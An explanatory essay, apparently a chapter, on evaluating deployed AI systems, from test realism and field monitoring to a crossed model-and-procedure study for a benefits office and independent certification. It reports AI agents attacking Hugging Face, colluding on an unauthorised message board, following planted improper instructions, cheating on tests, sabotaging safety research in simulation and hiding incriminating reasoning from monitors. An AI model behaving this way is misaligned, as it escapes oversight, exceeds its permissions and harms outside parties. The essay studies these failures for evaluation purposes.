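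Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research in a simulated company that used Claude Code, a coding agent. The simulation copied the real product's tools and message formats. When it was given ordinary coding tasks, models did little better than chance at telling its records from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models still labelled the sabotage scenarios as tests more often than they did real use. A task can seem unusual even when the tools are realistic. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might wait to commit sabotage until it was confident nobody would catch it.

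### The system that people actually use

A model that behaves identically in tests and in use may still produce different results, because the tools, users and permissions around it differ. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran each model alone and then with the confirmation policy that users get by default, which specifies when the model should stop and ask the user.

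| Misaligned outcomes | Model alone | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The difference between Sol and Astra is 15.4 percentage points without the policy and 5.0 with it, so a company that compared the models alone would overestimate how much it gained by switching to Astra. Deployment can also make conduct worse, for instance if an employee gives an agent access to the whole payments database because setting narrower permissions takes too long.

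Pan and colleagues advise retesting anything that a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow may have affected. Retesting for rare failures requires many runs. An office that updates its system every week and wants to show each time that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 may need 30,000 new runs a week without a failure, unless it can argue that the update left most of the system's behaviour unchanged.

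### Evidence from use

Because no test covers everything, evaluators also need evidence from outside it.

| Evidence | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Field monitoring | Real tasks, users and permissions | Misses conduct the monitor can't recognise |
| Incident reports | Harm that actually occurred | No record of how much use passed without harm |
| Replay of past traffic | Different models face the same tasks | Simulated consequences, and yesterday's tasks |
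| Outside evaluators | Independence from the developer | Little time, limited access and narrow tests |

**Field monitoring** counts what a system does in ordinary use. Interpreting the count requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of tool calls, and an estimate of how much the monitor misses. If a monitor flags 12 violations in a million calls and catches 60% of planted examples, the true number is probably nearer 20. Violations also tend to cluster, which makes the count less certain. In the self-driving car records that Pan and colleagues analysed, the variance of Waymo's and Pony AI's monthly counts was two to three times what independent events would produce, which makes the margins of error 1.4 to 1.7 times wider. Violations may also rise when an office moves its hardest cases to a new agent, even if that agent is better than the old one.

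Incident reports can reveal failures nobody thought to monitor, but they can't show how often failures occur. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. It rose without any new misconduct when OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, which it discovered only because it reviewed old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation and medicines, where reporting systems are well established. The United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, and the voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to serve as one. The EU's AI Act provides for incident reporting and monitoring after release, but these duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems.

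Replaying past conversations removes the problem of changing tasks. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final turn for the same past conversations, while another language model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which is reserved for conduct that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, zero such flags in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to 55 per million for each model.

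The replay was fairly realistic. A language model that had to pick the real record from each pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra nevertheless mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. A less obvious bias may matter more, because the monitor judged conduct from the models' reasoning traces, and Astra's traces leave out incriminating information more often than Sol's do. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misconduct that the monitor missed.

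Outside evaluators have less reason to overlook bad results, but they rely on the developer for access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo could not compare Astra's awareness with Sol's because it had never seen Sol's reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports the same difficulty more widely, and had to limit its analysis of awareness to models whose reasoning the researchers could consistently read.

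### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

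METR's discovery in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated gave some warning, but METR's tests could not show that hundreds of agents would cooperate against a real company. OpenAI found in its own investigation that very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, were central to the incident. An agent that can solve its assigned problem has less reason to look for another way to get the result, so a test with only solvable problems may never reveal this behavior.

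OpenAI then built tests based on what it had learned. In one, it gave models the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. In another, it gave an agent an ordinary browsing task and placed it near a simulated message board full of improper instructions.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
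| Speculated about contacting other agents during the hacking test | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

*Results from OpenAI. The first row is for maximum reasoning effort, without the safeguards used in production.*

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the rate of Sol's attacks beyond the authorised target at 48% rather than 55.4%. On either figure, a model already in public use misbehaved about half the time once someone had created the right conditions. The failure depended on those conditions and was not rare in the sense of the 3/n rule, so another 30,000 test runs without them would probably not have found it.

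Astra's zeros are encouraging but have the same weakness, because OpenAI designed these tests around an incident it already knew about. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets, though the training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a blog post, argues that a model could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests without being aligned. OpenAI found that models reasoned much more about grading or monitoring in this test than in the replay, although in Astra's case this was mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible.

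Tests by AISI, an outside evaluator, soon showed that the zeros guaranteed little. AISI's simulations offered a different opportunity, and Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. (AISI's later figure of 29.2% probably covers a different selection of runs.) When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. A company relying on the lower figure would need to check after every update that its own instructions still contained that restriction.

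## How could both be measured in one evaluation of a deployed system?

In its simulations, AISI changed only the model's instructions, so the new instructions probably caused the fall in Astra's attacks. The two benefits systems are harder to compare because System A and System B differ in both their models and their procedures. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing each model with each set of procedures.

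### Two models, two sets of procedures

In this invented study, both models decide the same 10,000 cases. System A's model makes 600 errors and System B's makes 1,200, and every error is a wrongful stop. Under System A's weak procedures, payments stop at once and nobody repairs an error before it does harm. Under System B's good procedures, with records, reasons and a delay, reviewers repair 70% of the errors in time. The remaining errors are:

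| Lasting errors | Weak procedures | Good procedures |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 600 | 180 |
| B's model | 1,200 | 360 |

The office in the original example was choosing between System A, with 600 lasting errors (top left), and System B, with 360 (bottom right). That comparison favours System B but doesn't show why. The table shows that A's model produces half as many lasting errors as B's when the procedures are the same (within a column), and that B's procedures remove 70% of lasting errors when the model is the same (within a row). The best combination is therefore A's model with B's procedures, which the office was not offered and could not have identified by comparing the two products.

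If reviewers repair a share r of the errors, B's model leaves 1,200 × (1 − r). That is fewer than 600 whenever r is above 50%. In general, a weaker model with good procedures does better than a stronger one without them if

r > 1 − (stronger model's errors / weaker model's errors)

If the weaker model made 2,400 errors, reviewers would have to repair more than 75%.

The researchers also have to decide whether to compare counts or proportions. Switching to A's model prevents 600 lasting errors under weak procedures but only 180 under good ones, although reviewers repair the same share of both models' errors. Counts are better for judging whether a stronger model is worth its price, and proportions for finding out whether repair depends on the model.

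### What crossed studies have found

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They split each average score into parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. The interaction is what a particular pairing of model and scaffold adds or loses beyond their separate effects. No scaffold was best for every model.

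These shares depend on which options the researchers include. For the counts in the benefits example, the same equation attributes 67% of the variance to procedures and 26% to the model, because the two sets of procedures differ so much. If the weaker set had repaired 65% of errors instead of none, and the other still 70%, the share for procedures would be about 5%. A small share for procedures may therefore mean only that the procedures tested were similar.

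Wang and colleagues measured task success. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) instead tested six models on safety benchmarks, each in four configurations. One scaffold, which splits a question among several model calls, made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 percentage points worse on a test of sycophancy and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better on the same questions. Averaging over all six models hides these opposite effects. The scaffold may also have changed the test, since it usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question. Before crediting a procedure with an improvement, researchers should check that the task is the same with and without it.

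More cases won't always make the result more general. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, at 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their rankings of the underlying models were much less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

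model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, testing with two scaffolds limits reliability to 0.67, while testing with ten raises the limit to 0.91. The benefits office can use its 10,000 cases to choose among the four combinations it tested. But with only two sets of procedures, it can't conclude that A's model is better regardless of the procedures used.

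The four cells also don't show which of System B's procedures caused the effect. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues removed one component of a scaffold at a time. Without its planning tool, one model's success on browser tasks fell from 18% to about zero, while another's stayed at 44%. The office could similarly remove the delay, then restore it and remove the written reasons, and measure how far the 70% falls each time.

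### Running it without harming claimants

No claimant has to lose money for this study. Under the weak procedures every error goes uncorrected, so researchers can count errors by recording what each model would have decided while officials decide the real cases. Under the good procedures, reviewers can check the models' decisions before any of them takes effect. An independent panel then determines the right answer for each case, without knowing which model produced which decision.

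Each reviewer should see the work of only one model. Someone who has spent a week finding few errors in model A's decisions may check model B's less carefully, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the lapse to model B. They should assign reviewers to models at random and use enough of them that one unusually sharp reviewer can't decide the result.

### When a stronger model's errors are harder to catch

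The table assumes that reviewers repair 70% of errors whichever model made them. A stronger model may get the easy cases right and leave reviewers with plausible mistakes. Suppose they still repair 70% of the errors from B's model but only 30% of those from A's:

| Under good procedures | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 600 | 1,200 |
| Repaired in time | 180 | 840 |
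| Lasting errors | 420 | 360 |

The weaker model now does better under the same procedures. A's model stays ahead only if reviewers repair more than 40% of its errors.

Researchers detect this interaction by comparing the two repair rates. With 600 and 1,200 errors, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points if the errors are independent, so a gap of 40 points would be easy to detect. A pilot with 500 cases would yield only about 30 and 60 errors, so the margin would be about 20 points.

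Reviewers may miss more of A's errors because those errors are subtle or because they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Planting extra errors might offset their rarity, but it wouldn't make subtle errors easier to see.

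The researchers can separate these causes by changing how often errors appear. For each model, they give some reviewers a set of cases in which 6% of the decisions are wrong and others a set in which 12% are. If reviewers catch a larger share of A's errors at 12%, rarity matters. If they still catch a smaller share of A's errors than of B's at the same frequency, A's errors are harder to recognise. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of control, in which an AI reviewer checked more when truthfully told that errors were more common, though this is not direct evidence about people.

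If another model replaced the human reviewers, even a strong one might overlook the same errors that A's model makes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more similar as capability rose.

It also helps to record error detection and correction separately. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff successfully correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors are repaired. In the simulated scheme that combines AI with ordinary review, a failed correction does more damage than a missed flag, because ordinary reviewers may still pick up an unflagged case but never see a flagged one again. If the office knew only the overall repair rate, it couldn't tell which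 step to improve.

### Measures that belong in the study

Lasting errors combine the effects of reasoning and procedure, so the office also needs measures of each.

| Property | What to record for each combination |
|---|---|
| Reasoning capability | Errors before review |
| Visibility | Share of sampled decisions that an outsider can reconstruct |
| Reversibility | Time to put right a wrong stop on a dummy account |
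| Legitimacy | Share of sampled decisions that pass each of the five checks |
| Side effects of review | Correct stops overturned, and staff hours |

The last row matters because the example so far assumes that review takes no staff time and that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 cases. For agents that take many steps, the staff hours may also have to include supervision while the system works, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its outputs.

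A dummy account can't show the harm left after correction, so researchers also have to ask real claimants, including those who never appealed.

Counting errors doesn't measure legitimacy. If no law lets the office use software for these decisions, even the 9,400 that A's model gets right lack authority. The crossed design can't estimate the effect of legal authority either, because the statute is the same in all four cells. It can show whether the good procedures give more people adequate reasons and a reviewer who can change the outcome. A lawyer has to determine whether the statute allows the software, preferably before recruitment of the 10,000 cases begins.

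Choosing how much each kind of error matters also involves a value judgement. The example counts only wrongful stops. A real system will also pay people who aren't entitled to benefits, and no experiment can determine how many wrongful payments are as bad as one family losing its income.

### One score, a profile or minimum standards

Suppose two more invented systems receive these results, in per cent:

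| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98 | 85 |
| Decisions an outsider can reconstruct | 96 | 70 |
| Errors repaired in time | 94 | 60 |
| Decisions made with proper authority | 20 | 85 |
| **Average** | **77** | **75** |

A single trust score ranks System C first, although C lacked authority for four decisions in five. An office that gave authority twice the weight of the other measures would rank D first, at 77 to 66. The case for a single score is that buyers have to choose one product and few will study four measures, but the score may be much less stable than it looks. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. He concludes that such a composite shouldn't decide whether a company deploys a model.

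A profile reports the results separately. It would show C's problem immediately, and it lets an office with strict audit duties give visibility more weight than an office whose decisions are easy to reverse would. However, a profile often produces no winner, and a supplier can advertise its three good numbers and leave out the fourth. Suppliers may not want to publish the full profile. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a company which documents its system's limitations reveals its weaknesses to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, a risk that a company can avoid by saying little.

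Minimum standards prevent a high score in one area from making up for a failure in another. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their reliability average for this reason. Any reasonable minimum for authority would exclude System C. But two nearly identical systems can fall on opposite sides of a minimum, sometimes by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent checks will pass all five only 77% of the time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also warn of a "floor-as-ceiling paradox", in which companies meet the minimum and stop improving.

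They suggest tiers like those of LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels of certification. LEED gives partial credit in areas such as water and energy, so a building doesn't need a perfect result in any one area. Tiers would give companies a reason to improve beyond the minimum, but partial credit would bring back the problem with System C. For decisions about people's income, it would be safer to set minimums for authority and for repairing errors first, then publish a profile of the systems that pass. A single score could still help rank those systems, as long as the office knows the weights.

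### When the measure becomes the target

Developers will optimise whatever the evaluation rewards. Suppose a standard requires reviewers to repair 70% of a system's errors, and they repair 300 of 600. The developer could pass by adding 600 errors so obvious that reviewers repair them all. The repair rate would rise from 50% to 75%, but the same 300 people would still lose their money. A limit on lasting errors would remove this incentive. But a developer could still meet that limit by approving nearly every claim, so the study also has to count wrongful payments.

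The choice of test can have a similar effect. Gringras found that models scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy when the same questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. The two formats were also scored differently, so he attributes the gap to the whole measuring method. A developer free to pick the format could therefore report a large improvement without changing its model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to define the measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. Auditors can also draw the cases after the developer has submitted its system, and interview claimants whom the office didn't choose.

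### Who should run the evaluation?

The supplier wants a sale, and the office may want to defend a system it has already bought, so neither should be the only judge. In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed independent certification with five design requirements:

- The results are standardised and comparable.
- Certifiers evaluate deployed systems, including the people and policies around the model.
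- They measure benefits as well as risks.
- A third party with no conflict of interest carries out the evaluation.
- The result is a signal that buyers, regulators and investors can use.

The crossed study would fit the second requirement well but the first less well, because a repair rate measured with one office's reviewers may not apply to another's. The third requirement would add questions such as whether eligible people get their money sooner. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing standards and tools and found that none required evidence of benefit to the people a system serves.

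Papakonstantinou and colleagues reject the objection that companies lack the means to produce this evidence. They say leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and check. That answers the objection for a large developer, but not for a benefits office that keeps no usable record. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law has more democratic authority than a voluntary label, and want certification to supplement regulation, partly because certification can start sooner.

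The objection they consider most practical is that buyers may not care. In response, they propose building certification into purchasing rules, as happened with SOC 2, a voluntary data security standard that became almost compulsory once large customers demanded it. Such rules are essential for public benefits, because a claimant can't take her claim to a better-certified office. Market pressure helps her only if the office that buys the system is held accountable for what happens to her.

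Certifiers can also become too close to the industry that pays them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call for public-interest governance and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. In the benefits example, a new version of the model or a cut in review staff would make the findings lapse. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they say the top two are not yet feasible.

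Some of this is now law in Illinois. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers of the most advanced models to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California's nor New York's comparable law requires such audits.

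The Illinois audit would not detect the 180 wrongful stops, and a company could pass it even if its model wrongly stopped thousands of payments. The audit checks whether a developer has followed the Act's rules, including the developer's own safety framework, which concerns catastrophes such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

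Other states are increasing the supply of evaluators. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Connecticut created a pilot programme for independent verification organisations in June 2026. In September, California's governor signed two laws. One sets up a voluntary framework for such organisations, and the other, according to CIO Dive, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Even if no law requires it, a benefits office can make the crossed study a condition of the contract and have an outside evaluator run it before any payments stop.
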